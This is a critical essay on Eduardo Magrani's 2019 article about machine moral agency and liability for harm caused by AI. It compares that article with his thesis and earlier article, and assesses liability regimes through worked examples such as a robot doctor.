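# Eduardo Magrani's "New perspectives on ethics and the laws of artificial intelligence" (2019)

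## What is the article, and what does a reader need to know first?

*New perspectives on ethics and the laws of artificial intelligence* (2019) is an article by the Brazilian legal scholar Eduardo Magrani on how law and ethics should treat machines that learn and act with some independence. It appeared on 13 September 2019 in *Internet Policy Review*, a journal on internet regulation. Magrani then taught in Rio de Janeiro, at the law school of the Fundação Getúlio Vargas (FGV), the business school Ibmec and the Pontifical Catholic University (PUC-Rio). FGV had already published his comments on the Brazilian government's consultation about a national plan for the "internet of things".

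The article sets out three questions: whether machines have morality, which liability regime should apply when an advanced machine causes damage, and which ethical guidelines should steer the development of such machines.

Magrani argues that no technology is morally neutral, and that intelligent machines act as agents within networks of people, institutions and things. He thinks existing liability rules fall short because so many participants can contribute to a harm that a victim may be unable to trace it to any one of them. He proposes that the participants share liability, each according to what it could control or influence. His guidelines are a set of values, including fairness, privacy and transparency, that designers should build into machines from the start, within the limits set by human rights. He also considers a question outside his opening list, whether the law could one day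 treat a machine as a person. He writes that the reasons for this "are not there yet", but he wants lawmakers to keep the possibility open.

### From thesis to article

Most of this argument goes back to Magrani's doctoral thesis, *A Internet das Coisas* (2018). The title means "the internet of things", a term for everyday objects with sensors, computing power and a network connection. The thesis opens with examples such as a house that switches on the lights and heats dinner when its owner heads home, and a sensor that tells a farmer when an animal is ill or pregnant. PUC-Rio's examiners approved the thesis on 17 April 2018. Caitlin Sampaio Mulholland, a law professor at the university, supervised it. She later recalled that the subject had first struck her as close to science fiction, a marriage of *Star Trek* and *The Jetsons*.

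The thesis is 333 pages long, and about a third of it deals with privacy and data protection. The material in the 2019 article comes from the last chapter, on the ethics of "things". One part of that chapter is about governing algorithms and the objects that contain them. Another presents law as a "meta-technology", a technology that governs other technologies.

Magrani published this material several times. FGV's press published *A internet das coisas* (2018), a book with the same main title as the thesis. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation with an office in Rio, published *Entre dados e robôs* ("Between data and robots", 2018), a shorter version of the thesis. In it, Magrani notes that he reused parts of the FGV book. Mulholland's recollection comes from her foreword to *Entre dados e robôs*.

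Magrani then published an English article, *Governance of Internet of Things and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in the last 2018 issue of *Revista Direitos Culturais*, a journal from Santo Ângelo in southern Brazil. The article is largely a condensed translation of the thesis's pages on governance. Its abstract matches the thesis's almost word for word, and in it Magrani still calls the text "this thesis". The same slip appears in a footnote on insurance for robots in the 2019 article.

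*Internet Policy Review* received the manuscript of "New perspectives" on 26 September 2018, so the two English articles were in preparation at about the same time. The journal gives 10 December 2018 as the date of review, nine months before publication. The articles are two versions of one argument, so citing both adds no support for it just because they agree.

### What changed between 2018 and 2019

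The two articles match sentence for sentence over long stretches. Both describe the same aeroplane accident and the same misbehaving chatbot, and both give much the same survey of liability models. They also share the central proposal, that participants should share liability according to their "spheres of control and influence", so the 2019 article did not introduce that idea. The new part is the material Magrani put around it.

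Magrani's 2018 article begins with some eight pages on the governance of algorithms. They cover the historian Yuval Noah Harari on the "religion of data", the difficulty of explaining an algorithm's output and a New York City bill on the algorithms that city agencies use. Magrani cut these pages from the 2019 article, which turns almost at once to the moral standing of technology. The 2018 article also reprints the 23 principles for beneficial AI that came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The 2019 article instead includes Asilomar in a list of eighteen initiatives.

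The most regrettable cut is a long quotation from M. C. Elish, then at Columbia University, on the "moral crumple zone". Elish argues that a human in a highly automated system can end up absorbing blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Her everyday comparison is the airline employee at the gate of a cancelled flight, whom angry passengers shout at although he neither caused the cancellation nor could reverse it. Magrani worries about "distributed irresponsibility", his name for harm that nobody ends up answering for, while Elish describes harm that the wrong person answers for. A scheme for sharing liability has to avoid both, and without the quotation the 2019 article says less about the risk that the human nearest the machine will be wrongly blamed.

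Magrani also omits Mulholland's name from the 2019 article. In 2018 he credited her with a theory about presuming causation when a victim can identify the group behind a harm but not the member who caused it. In 2019 he attributes the idea to "some scholars".

The additions mostly concern law and economics:

- Magrani summarises the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission published in April 2019, with their seven requirements from human oversight to accountability. He must have written this passage after the journal's review date.
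- He compares the incentives under strict liability, where a party pays for harm however careful it was, with those under negligence, where it pays only if it failed to take due care.
- He borrows a scale of machine autonomy from the Israeli researcher Karni Chagal-Feferkorn. It runs from a Roomba vacuum cleaner through an autopilot and a self-driving vehicle to a hypothetical robot doctor. One of its criteria is how many stages of a decision (observe, orient, decide, act) the machine handles itself.
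- He brings back the thesis's idea of law as a meta-technology, which the 2018 article had left out.

The economics and parts of the discussion of autonomy draw on a Portuguese text that Magrani wrote with Viola and Silva. By 2019 he had become more cautious about legal personality for robots.

In 2018 Magrani wrote that consensus was still far off on "appropriate ethical parameters" for intelligent things. In the 2019 article he changed this to "appropriate legal parameters" and added that ethical guidelines had made many advances. The change shows the article's overall direction, from ethics toward law. By then there were many guidelines and most were similar, but he thought there was still no settled rule about who pays for harm.

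Not all of Magrani's revisions to his 2018 article are improvements. In 2018 he wrote that courts had not yet clearly defined the duties of people who create AI, and he cited a 1990 article by George S. Cole. The 2019 article extends the claim to "the courts worldwide" and drops the citation. The claim may well have been true, but a 1990 source could not show what courts had done by 2018, and neither the 2018 nor the 2019 article surveys any case law.

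### What kind of work it is

That gap is typical of the article, which builds a conceptual and legal argument from existing literature. It contains no experiment or dataset, and Magrani doesn't work through court decisions or any one country's civil code, as a legal scholar might. One of the article's two tables comes from a UNESCO study of robot ethics and the other from Chagal-Feferkorn. His main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it began posting racist and antisemitic messages. He relies largely on a paper by Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky for this example.

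Philosophers and sociologists of technology developed, for their own purposes, a description of how people and things act together. Magrani's contribution is to use it to decide how the law should distribute the cost of harm. The success of this approach depends on whether the description is clear enough to support a legal conclusion and whether a judge could apply that conclusion to a real case, so data could not settle whether it works.

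### The basic terms

Magrani, following the Dutch theorist Peter Kroes, defines a *technical artifact* as a physical object that humans have designed and made, with a technical function and a plan for its use. An aeroplane, for example, is made to carry people and goods through the air and comes with instructions for doing so. A tree trunk is not an artifact, but a closet made from its wood is. Magrani excludes works of art on the ground that they have no concrete practical use. An object with a function can also be judged by how well it performs that function. An aeroplane can be bad or fail to work, but it makes little sense to say that a stone is out of order.

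To carry passengers, an aeroplane needs pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, airports, airlines and regulators, as well as rules that connect them. Together they form a *sociotechnical system*, a network of people, institutions and things that work towards a goal. Magrani stresses that such a system's behaviour depends on the "sum of the agency" of its members, which makes it harder to predict than any single artifact. However, laws and policies can change the system's operating procedures. When an aeroplane crashes, he writes, one has to examine what lay within each participant's control and influence. He later applies the same approach to systems that contain learning algorithms.

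The habit of counting things among the participants comes from *actor-network theory*, an approach associated with the French anthropologist Bruno Latour. In this theory, a participant is any person or thing that makes a difference to what happens. Latour calls it an *actant* because the word "actor" suggests a human being. One of his examples, which Magrani discusses in the thesis, is the speed bump. Legislators and engineers who want drivers to slow down could post a police officer on the street, but they lay a ridge of asphalt instead, and the ridge does part of the officer's job. Calling the bump an actant means that traffic moves differently because it is there, not that it wants anything or deserves credit.

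Something can make a difference without being responsible for the result, though the two are easy to confuse. The word "responsible" also has two senses. *Moral responsibility* means deserving praise or blame. *Legal liability* means having to answer in law for a harm, usually by paying for it. They often coincide, but a person can have one without the other. Suppose a storm breaks a fence and a dog gets out and bites a passer-by. In a legal system that holds owners strictly liable for their animals, the owner has to pay even if nobody blames him. A driver who reads messages at the wheel and happens to hit no one deserves blame but owes no damages.

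Magrani does not always distinguish responsibility from liability, perhaps partly because the Portuguese *responsabilidade* covers both and both English articles credit a translator. The thesis contains a discussion of the "responsabilidade moral" of non-human agents, which becomes "moral and legal liability" in the 2018 article. In the 2019 article, he still writes of "assigning responsibility" under consumer law, where he plainly means liability.

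To win damages, a claimant normally has to prove a *causal nexus*, the link between someone's conduct and the harm. Carelessness alone is not enough. If a mechanic leaves a bolt loose but the aeroplane crashes because birds flew into its engines, the mechanic was careless but did not cause the passengers' harm. Investigators can distinguish the two possible causes in that example, but the link can be much harder to establish when a machine has kept learning after it left the factory, from data that many people supplied. Magrani's case against the existing rules starts from this difficulty.

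A *legal person* is anything the law treats as having rights and duties, which includes companies as well as human beings. A company can own a building, sign a contract and be sued, and its debts are its own, not its employees'. An AI system is not a legal person under the law that Magrani describes. A court cannot order it to pay compensation, so a human being or an organisation has to pay for any damage it does.

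## In what sense does the article treat machines as moral agents?

Near the end of the article, Magrani asks his readers to think of intelligent things "not as mere tools but as moral machines". A footnote to his introduction is much milder. There he explains that by "agents" he means actants in Latour's sense. He gets from the footnote to the conclusion in roughly five steps:

1. Technologies shape how people perceive the world and what they do in it. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek therefore calls them "moral mediators", and Magrani concludes that no technology is morally neutral.
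2. People make an artifact for a purpose, and its function and plan of use carry that purpose. Magrani takes this from a 2011 book by Pieter Vermaas, Peter Kroes and others, and infers that artifacts have "an intrinsically moral character".
3. In a sociotechnical system, the outcome is "a sum of actants' actions". The participants also form one another through their relations, which the American theorist Karen Barad calls intra-action.
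4. Chairs and glasses are "domesticated": people know what to expect from them. Learning algorithms and robots are not, and Magrani treats their unpredictability as a sign of greater autonomy and agency.
5. The law should therefore give things different moral status and different levels of liability, according to their capacity for agency and influence.

### What "agent" can mean

"Agent" can mean anything that makes a difference, as a speed bump does. It can also mean something that acts for moral reasons, which takes some grasp of right and wrong, or something that others may hold to account by demanding reasons, blaming it or making it pay compensation. A competent adult is an agent in all three senses. A toddler makes a difference to a household, but nobody holds him to account for breaking a vase.

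In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) applies the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's conditions for accountability to AI. The agent must face a choice between right and wrong, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. Dai argues that AI systems fail this standard, mainly because they lack the necessary control. A system might represent complex moral judgements and still be unable to act on them.

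Most of Magrani's argument, including his claims about mediation and the sum of actions, is about the effects machines have, and a thing can have effects without having reasons. On acting morally, he cites Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who argue that increasingly autonomous robots need moral decision-making skills for our own safety. Their argument is advice to engineers, not evidence that any machine already has such skills.

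Better evidence has appeared since Magrani's article. Dai mentions a 2023 study in which the language model GPT-4 scored in the graduate-student range on a psychological test of moral development. Dai doubts that a system becomes a moral agent by answering such questions as if it were a person, but the result is at least relevant, and Magrani offers nothing comparable. Nor does he say that existing law holds machines accountable. His use of "moral" in "moral machines" therefore rests largely on the claim about built-in purposes.

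### Whose purposes?

That claim is weaker than it looks. A hotel attaches a clumsy weight to its room keys so that guests will hand them in at the desk. Latour wrote that the weight acts more morally than the guest. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, count this among his irritating formulations. The weight serves the hotel's purpose, and if that purpose were bad we would complain to the hotel. "Intrinsically" suggests a character that the object has by itself, but the weight's character comes from the people who designed it.

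A defender of Magrani could reply that an object's purpose can outlast the people who gave it that purpose. A speed bump goes on slowing traffic after the officials who ordered it have retired, so criticism of the bump isn't just criticism of them. I think this is right, and it is a good reason to inspect objects as well as intentions, but it does not give the object any duties.

Magrani grounds an artifact's moral character in its makers' goals. This argument works better for a chair than for learning machines such as chatbots, which interest him most. Barbetta, in *Is My Car Evil?*, a review of theories that extend moral agency beyond humans, considers a reading of Verbeek on which things are moral because humans made them. That reading does not explain artifacts that act in ways their makers did not intend. Magrani has the same problem, since he attributes more agency to learning machines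 because they do such things.

### The departure from Latour

Magrani credits Latour with breaking down the division between humans and things, but complains that Latour "places objects with different complexities and values at the same level". Magrani wants to place them on a scale instead, which is sensible for lawmakers because no statute could treat a drinking glass and a surgical robot alike.

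Latour may not have been ranking anything. John Law, who helped found actor-network theory, wrote that denying a fundamental difference between people and objects is "an analytical stance, not an ethical position". Bengtsson quotes this in *Ethics Exists in Communication* (2018) and adds that Latour himself denied that technical objects have any obvious moral dignity of their own. But Fritz and colleagues point out that Latour also wrote, about a shooting, that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants". His texts therefore support both an analytical and a moral reading. If the analytical reading is right, Magrani is correcting a moral ranking that the theory never contained, and he also can't use the theory to show that things have moral status.

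It is also unclear what the scale should measure. Influence alone is not enough. Barbetta compares an army of drones with a tsunami. Both can kill people, but few would call the tsunami a moral agent. Unpredictability is not enough either, since dice are unpredictable. Magrani also explains this unpredictability in two different ways. Sometimes he says that people have not yet lived with these machines long enough to foresee the risks, in which case the machines' supposed agency should shrink as we get used to them. Elsewhere he calls the technologies "unforeseeable by design" because they go on learning.

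Hildebrandt's *Smart technologies* (2020), published in the same journal a year later, offers a more careful scale. It defines agency as the capability to act autonomously, perceive and respond to changes, endure as a unit over time and adapt to new circumstances. "Autonomously" here means pursuing a goal without the designer stepping in, which Hildebrandt distinguishes from human agency. By this definition, a water tap has no agency, a thermostat has a minimal kind, and a thermostat that learns its owner's habits has more. Hildebrandt also distinguishes systems that follow fixed logic, systems that learn from data, and systems in which many agents interact. Even systems with fixed logic can surprise people in a complicated environment, so surprise is not a measure of a machine's agency. Magrani could have graded machines this way without bringing in moral status.

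Magrani also combines the idea of a sum with Barad's idea of intra-action in one sentence, though the two are hard to reconcile. A sum has separate parts that each contribute something, while intra-action means that the parts do not exist as separate agents before they relate to one another. His plan to divide liability by what each participant could control depends on the parts being separate.

### Tay

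Magrani's main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that he writes "shaped its worldview" from its conversations on Twitter. This wording makes Tay sound like a young person led astray by others. Microsoft blamed the chatbot's offensive posts on a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, don't accept this as an excuse. Software that learns from the public always has this sort of vulnerability, they argue, so its developers carry an additional "burden of care". Magrani takes several duties from them:

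- Developers should restrict a potentially dangerous program's contact with the public until they have tested it intensively in a controlled environment.
- They should watch it closely after launch, which for Tay meant the first 24 hours.
- They should tell consumers about its vulnerabilities and about what unexpected behaviour could lead to.

The duty to test would probably not have been enough, since Microsoft said it had built in filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. Monitoring looks more promising. Miller and colleagues claim it would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public and denied the attackers an audience. That seems optimistic unless somebody had approved each tweet before it went out, but even a slower check would have limited the damage.

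All these duties fall on people. In earlier work, which they quote, the same three computer scientists extend responsibility to those who buy, train or deploy such a program, but never to the program itself. They also want developers to limit the use of code that modifies itself, and would rather have artificial agents that are "boringly predictable". Magrani leaves this out. He considers flaws natural, and even desirable if they help a technology improve faster. In a footnote he adds that whatever the design and the user manual don't cover is beyond the engineer's control. Miller and colleagues are stricter and don't accept ignorance of a program's future behaviour as an excuse.

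Tay is an odd example for Magrani to rely on. Nobody at Microsoft could have predicted a particular tweet, but they could have predicted that a bot that learned from strangers would pick up things they didn't want. Magrani counts this unpredictability towards the machine's agency, while his own source treats it as a reason to expect more of the developers. Tay affected what people read that day, but it could not judge the credibility of those teaching it, so it fell far short of the understanding that List and Pettit require.

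### The critics and the relational reply

The academic critics discussed here address the general question or Magrani's sources rather than his article. One reader objected directly in a comment below Magrani's text in October 2019, writing that such machines "do not understand what is right and wrong".

*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) builds on the same thought. Since Aristotle, philosophers have tied responsibility to control over an action and knowledge of what one is doing. Coeckelbergh grants that AI may have agency, but holds that it lacks the freedom and consciousness that moral agency requires, so only humans can be responsible. He says openly that he assumes this so that he can move on to other arguments, and the paper does not defend the assumption.

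Fritz and colleagues criticize Verbeek, Luciano Floridi and Deborah Johnson for counting what computers do, in different ways, as "agency" or "moral agency". Floridi calls a program a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive and its actions have morally significant results, even though it bears no responsibility. Fritz and colleagues reply that avalanches and falling roof tiles also do harm, but nobody calls them moral. Johnson reserves responsibility for humans but still speaks of the "causal agency" of things. They find this term misleading and think "factor" or "cause" would be enough.

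Fritz and colleagues' criticism of Verbeek matters most here because Magrani begins from Verbeek's view that moral agency emerges from the mixture of people and technology and belongs to neither alone. They admire this as a description of how people live with machines, but object that if intention and freedom also emerge only from the mixture, it becomes hard to identify who is responsible. Magrani is less exposed to this objection because, unlike Verbeek, he treats the participants as separable and wants to examine what each could control.

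The best reply on Magrani's side is that a relational description includes influences that a tool model misses. In January 2018 a car on autopilot drove into a parked fire engine on a Californian motorway at about 100 km/h, without injuring anyone. Barbetta points out that the software had changed the driver's job from steering to supervising, and that people who only supervise tend to stop paying attention. A few months later the manufacturer began reminding drivers much more often to hold the wheel. Its chief executive had worried that people wouldn't use a system that annoyed them too much. The driver's inattention was thus partly due to the design, which was partly due to a commercial judgement. Someone who saw the car as just a tool with working brakes would naturally conclude that the driver was careless, and overlook both influences.

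Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, make a similar case for healthcare. They describe Noah, a composite drawn from two research projects, as a boy who washes his hands compulsively. A wristband measures his skin conductance and heart rate and gives him a gentle signal when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy. Here the child acts automatically, and the device is meant to help him choose again. It could also do harm while working as intended. His family might use its signals to avoid every stressful situation, which would worsen his anxiety, or he might come to depend on it. Kropp and Renner call the joint result "co-agency".

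Even so, they conclude that people cannot readily delegate responsibility to AI components. One of their reasons is that humans can change technology but technology cannot change itself, which fits badly with a wristband that may adjust its own thresholds. Their better reason is that somebody other than the AI system always has to authorise its use. They are also more radical than Magrani in thinking it ineffective to fix in advance how responsibility divides among people, organisations and machines, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to base a liability rule on relational theory.

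The critics can accept nearly everything in these two cases. Coeckelbergh himself wants investigators to look at "many things" as well as many hands, such as how a faulty sensor interacts with an aeroplane's software. A court can trace such influences while holding that only people and organisations are accountable for them. The relational description is useful as a method of investigation, but I don't see that calling the machine a moral agent adds anything to it.

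### Law as a meta-technology

This criticism leaves Magrani's proposals for lawmakers mostly intact. He worries about "techno-regulation", in which technology steers what people do, sometimes in violation of their rights. He wants law to take the lead instead, as a "meta-technology", which he compares to a pipeline that all content and actions would pass through. In practice, legislators would require designers to build the values he lists into their technology.

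Magrani draws the values themselves from the European Commission's guidelines, which call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Their first requirement is "human agency and oversight", where the agency is the user's. Other requirements are that people know when they are dealing with a machine and that outsiders can audit its algorithms and data. A regulator could adopt the whole list while regarding AI as a tool, and would only have to accept that design influences people.

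Someone still has to decide which values to build into machines. Verbeek gives designers much of this responsibility, but designers work for companies, and Barbetta observes that the best autopilot for a carmaker is not necessarily the safest. Actor-network theory cannot settle which values to choose, because it has no account of what is good. Magrani fills this gap with human rights and the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that legitimate law comes from public argument among citizens. This is an improvement on leaving ethics to engineers. Hildebrandt, who fears that companies use ethics to avoid regulation, likewise looks to legislation, supervision and case law.

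But Magrani says little about who would take part in the deliberation, or how a rule could change once it is built into a product. The pipeline image makes this more worrying, because a driver can't contest a built-in rule like a speed bump the way they can contest a speeding fine. Kropp and Renner, who also draw on Habermas, ask for designs that people can revise, so that technical feasibility does not determine what is desirable.

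Habermas's theory also fits poorly with the idea of machines as agents in the public sphere. Citizens who deliberate give reasons and answer objections. The chatbot Tay posted to a large public but could not justify anything it said. A bot like that can distort a debate without being a participant in it, and the distortion is a good reason to regulate it.

Magrani nevertheless asks for a "post-humanist perspective" together with a "human rights based approach". Whether the two are compatible depends on the kind of post-humanism. Bengtsson reads Latour as holding that humans are not special and should not regard themselves as special, so ranking other things below them is unethical. That view is hard to reconcile with giving humans rights because they are human. John Law's version is easier to combine with human rights, because a sociologist may describe people and objects in the same terms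 and still accord people their usual rights and duties. Magrani ranks things by their capacities and wants regulation to preserve fundamental rights and the human species, which puts him closer to Law. Magrani's two commitments are compatible if post-humanism is only a way of describing who and what contributed to an outcome. But then recognising things as agents means no more than it did in his footnote, and a claim that machines deserve moral status would need a separate argument.

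## Who should pay when an intelligent machine causes harm?

When a machine injures someone, somebody has to bear the cost, whether or not the machine is a moral agent. Magrani fears that the victim will often bear it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe how many participants can be involved in one automated car. Besides the driver, one company builds the car, a second supplies the digital systems and a third the machine learning, which uses data from other drivers. Public agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Suppose the car hits a cyclist. Its software has kept learning since the sale, so inspecting a new car of the same model won't reveal what went wrong. The carmaker blames the data, the software company blames the driver, and the driver blames the car. The cyclist can prove her injuries but not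 whose conduct caused them, so she fails to establish a causal nexus and receives no compensation.

Magrani calls this outcome "distributed irresponsibility". He adds that a victim may struggle to prove that the machine was defective, and especially that it was already defective when it left the factory.

### The routes in existing law

Magrani first considers a rule that whoever had a program created must answer for anything it does. He follows *Liability for damages caused by artificial intelligence* (Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė, 2015) in attributing the rule to Article 12 of a UN convention on electronic communications in contracts. But Article 12, as adopted (United Nations, 2005), contains no such rule. It provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what an automated system did in making it.

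The sentence about responsibility comes from the explanatory note that the UN's trade-law commission (UNCITRAL) published with its *2005 Electronic Contracts Convention*. The note's sentence is about "any message generated by the machine", such as an order that a purchasing program sends to a supplier. Magrani changes "message" to "action", which makes it sound like a rule about injuries. The convention covers only contracts between parties in different countries, and the cyclist has no contract with the programmer.

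The note also explains that lawyers attribute a system's actions to a person on the assumption that the system stays within its preset programming, but it mentions that future computers might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. The commission thus anticipated the difficulty Magrani raises but did not resolve it. UNCITRAL's later Model Law on Automated Contracting expressly includes non-deterministic systems, though it too deals only with contracts.

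A second approach treats the machine like a child or an animal. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) explain in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* that parents and dog owners often have to pay without being at fault, because the law assumes they have some control. Magrani would extend this to producers, programmers and the users who "trained" the machine, so the Twitter users who taught Tay its insults might have to pay damages along with Microsoft. In 2018 Magrani raised an objection to this analogy that he later dropped, which was that Google's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself. But a company still set up and ran that training.

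A third route makes programmers or users liable if they acted deceitfully, or if they acted negligently and could have predicted the result. Magrani takes it from Gabriel Hallevy's work on criminal law. Magrani wrote "crimes" here in his 2018 article and changed it to "damages" in 2019. As a civil rule, it is close to ordinary negligence, and it helps victims least when a machine does something nobody could have predicted.

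The fourth route is product liability. George S. Cole, writing in 1990, set five conditions for it:

- the AI is a "product";
- the defendant sells it;
- it reaches the injured person without substantive change;
- it is defective;
- the defect is the source of the damage.

The third condition may not hold for a machine that learns after it is sold, because its buyers are paying for it to change. The fourth can fail too. Custers and colleagues imagine a drone that avoids an airliner by crashing to the ground, where it injures a passer-by. The passer-by has medical bills, but it is hard to call the drone defective because it did what its makers intended.

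Cole himself thought that product liability was only partly applicable. Magrani reported this reservation in 2018 but left it out in 2019. Cole expected negligence to become the most suitable rule as the field matured and professionals set standards, but he also saw that negligence would be hard to apply to errors nobody could predict or avoid.

Magrani cites a table from a 2017 UNESCO study that sets out who should be responsible for three kinds of robot decision. If a robot chooses from a fixed set of options by strict criteria, its producer is responsible, and legislation and technical standards regulate it. If the robot has some flexibility, the designer, manufacturer, seller and user are all responsible, under codes of practice and the precautionary principle. If a human controls the robot's decisions and can take over to prevent serious harm, human beings are responsible and the regulation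 is "moral".

Magrani's concern is the second of these cases, for which the table lists four parties without dividing responsibility among them. It also relies on codes of practice where a victim most needs an enforceable rule. Magrani accepts that the table will not be enough.

### Strict liability against negligence

Magrani compares the incentives under the two rules without numbers, but an example makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100,000, an expected loss of 10,000. The developer can spend 3,000 on care to reduce the chance to 5% and the expected loss to 5,000. Suppose also that victims can prove causation and courts consider a developer who skips this care negligent.

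| Expected cost | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---:|---:|
| To the developer, without care | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| To the developer, with care | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| To the victim, with care | 0 | 5,000 |

Care pays under both rules. The difference is who bears the remaining 5,000: the developer under strict liability, the victim under negligence.

The liability rule also affects which machines are sold. If each machine earns the developer 7,000 before these costs, a careful developer keeps 4,000 under negligence and sells the machine, although other people bear expected losses of 5,000. Under strict liability, the developer would lose 1,000 and have no reason to sell. Magrani points out that negligence gives victims more reason to be careful. That matters for someone who can step away from a robotic saw, but not for a patient under anaesthetic.

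A precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the *reduction* in expected damage, but Magrani compares its cost with the whole expected damage. Suppose the expected damage is 10,000, and care costing 6,000 would prevent 5,000 of it. This care passes Magrani's test, yet it raises the total cost from 10,000 to 11,000. His test works if the precaution removes the risk entirely, which may be the case he had in mind.

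Under strict liability, the mistake does little harm because the developer pays for both precautions and damage and can compare the two costs itself. Under negligence, a judge who followed Magrani's test would find the developer careless for not spending the 6,000, so the developer would spend it to avoid an expected bill of 10,000.

The example so far assumes that victims can prove causation, which distributed irresponsibility prevents. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to connect the defendant to the harm. If they manage this only half the time, the developer can expect to pay 5,000 without care and 5,500 with it (3,000 for the care and 2,500 in damages), so carelessness is cheaper. Under negligence, care would cost the developer 3,000 and carelessness 5,000, so the developer would still take care unless the chance of proof fell below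 30%. Magrani presents distributed irresponsibility as a problem of compensation, but it can also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents.

### Sharing by control and influence

Magrani's own proposal, which takes up one sentence of the 2019 article, is to share liability according to each participant's sphere of control and influence. Influence over other participants, including the machines, also counts.

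Magrani models this on an air crash, but an injured airline passenger does not have to work out who controlled what. Custers and colleagues explain that the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, lets the passenger claim from the airline. The airline may then sue whoever was at fault, though it rarely does, because such suits are expensive and can upset complex contracts. Aviation law thus separates the question of who pays the victim from the question of who bears the cost in the end, while Magrani treats them together.

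His main test case is the robot doctor, which could replace a physician in diagnosis and surgery. For now, he thinks, the manufacturer should pay for what such machines do. As they gain independence, this rule may no longer fit. Suppose a robot doctor prescribes a drug to a patient whose file records an allergy to it, and the harm comes to 100,000. The participants might have had these spheres of control:

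- The developer chose the training data and set the level of certainty below which the machine consults a human.
- The hospital bought the machine, connected it to the patient records and decided how many physicians would supervise it.
- The physician on duty could overrule a prescription, if a warning arrived in time.
- The machine gave the allergy too little weight.

Magrani's test partly settles who should pay. If the hospital had switched off the warnings to save time, it should pay a large part of the compensation and the physician little or nothing. In this case, the test works better than a rule that blames whoever stood nearest to the patient.

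The test doesn't assign weights, however. One judge might make the developer pay 60,000 and the hospital 40,000, another might reverse the figures, and nothing in the article would show which was right. Magrani suggests looking at how many parameters the algorithm used and how decisive its choice was in causing the damage, but neither measure can be converted into a percentage.

Magrani also doesn't say who has to prove what. The patient would need the developer's settings and the hospital's logs to show what anyone controlled, so the difficulty of proof would remain in another form. Custers and colleagues, who also favour proportional liability based on control or influence, would reverse the burden of proof, so that every participant is liable unless it proves that it had no control at all. They would also recognise smaller duties, such as an engineer's duty to report a risk that only others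 can fix. They leave the exact shares to the courts, and in a footnote they worry about the cost of suing ten defendants instead of one.

If a court assigns 40% of the responsibility to the machine's own decision, 40% of the damages will go unpaid unless an insurer or a fund covers them. The court could make the developer pay that part, but then assigning a share to the machine would achieve nothing.

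Magrani writes that the more independently the robot doctor decides, the more remote human responsibility becomes. He adds that the manufacturer's responsibility increases if it programs the robot to consult a human when the robot is unsure. A further problem is that a manufacturer could therefore reduce its liability by removing this safeguard. To avoid this, the test would have to count the decision to give up control as an exercise of control.

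### Mulholland and Floridi

Magrani discussed Mulholland's presumption of causation in 2018 and found it insufficient. Under this presumption, the victim has to prove that damage occurred and that it came from a group's activity, but not which member of the group caused it.

Magrani objects that harm in a sociotechnical system often results from several actions combined, so there may be no single hidden culprit. A developer and a hospital, for example, might make mistakes that are harmless until they combine. This differs from the case of two hunters who fire at once, where only one of them hits a walker. But his objection is mainly about fairness among those who pay. A presumption against the whole group would still be a considerable improvement for the patient, and the members could argue about their shares afterwards.

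Three Portuguese lawyers develop this solution in a chapter of *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2024), edited by Sousa Antunes, Freitas and colleagues. If several participants each acted wrongfully in a way that could have caused the damage, the victim should be able to claim the full sum from any of them (*joint and several liability*). Whoever pays can recover the others' shares. The participants need not have worked together or known of one another. The solution depends on fault, so it doesn't help the victim if everyone was careful.

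Mulholland has proposed a stronger rule for that case. Ribeiro (2022) quotes her as wanting to revive the theory of *development risk*, which concerns dangers that nobody could have discovered when a product came out. Companies that develop or exploit AI would also pay for harm from these dangers, on grounds of social solidarity.

Floridi (2016) gives a more sweeping answer in *Faultless responsibility*. He considers harm that arises from actions that are each morally neutral. He would hold every agent that causally contributed fully responsible by default, whatever it intended, and then allow exceptions. This is meant to prevent harm, because more people will call for caution if everyone knows in advance that all of them will be held responsible for the result.

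Magrani illustrates the default and the exceptions with two Dutch rulings. Traffic law let at most two cyclists ride side by side. When three did, the Dutch Supreme Court held in 1948 that all three were fully responsible, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. On one river, at most three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the court held only the fourth responsible, since the other three could not easily move.

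The rulings depend on who could have corrected the situation, which is close to Magrani's test of control. But Magrani wants to divide the compensation among the agents, while Floridi by default holds each agent fully responsible. In the robot doctor's case, Floridi would first hold the developer, the hospital and the physician each fully responsible, and might then excuse a physician who never received a warning. His theory concerns moral responsibility, though, which he says is separate from legal liability. He also concedes that his theory may make people too cautious.

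### Is there a gap?

Some philosophers doubt that autonomous machines leave a gap in responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, compares the user of such a machine with a driver who has epilepsy. The driver knows he could have a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist when he has one. He can't control the car at that moment, but he is responsible because he knowingly took the risk. Similarly, the occupant of a self-driving car can't predict a particular collision but knows that such cars can hit people. The chapter allows that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

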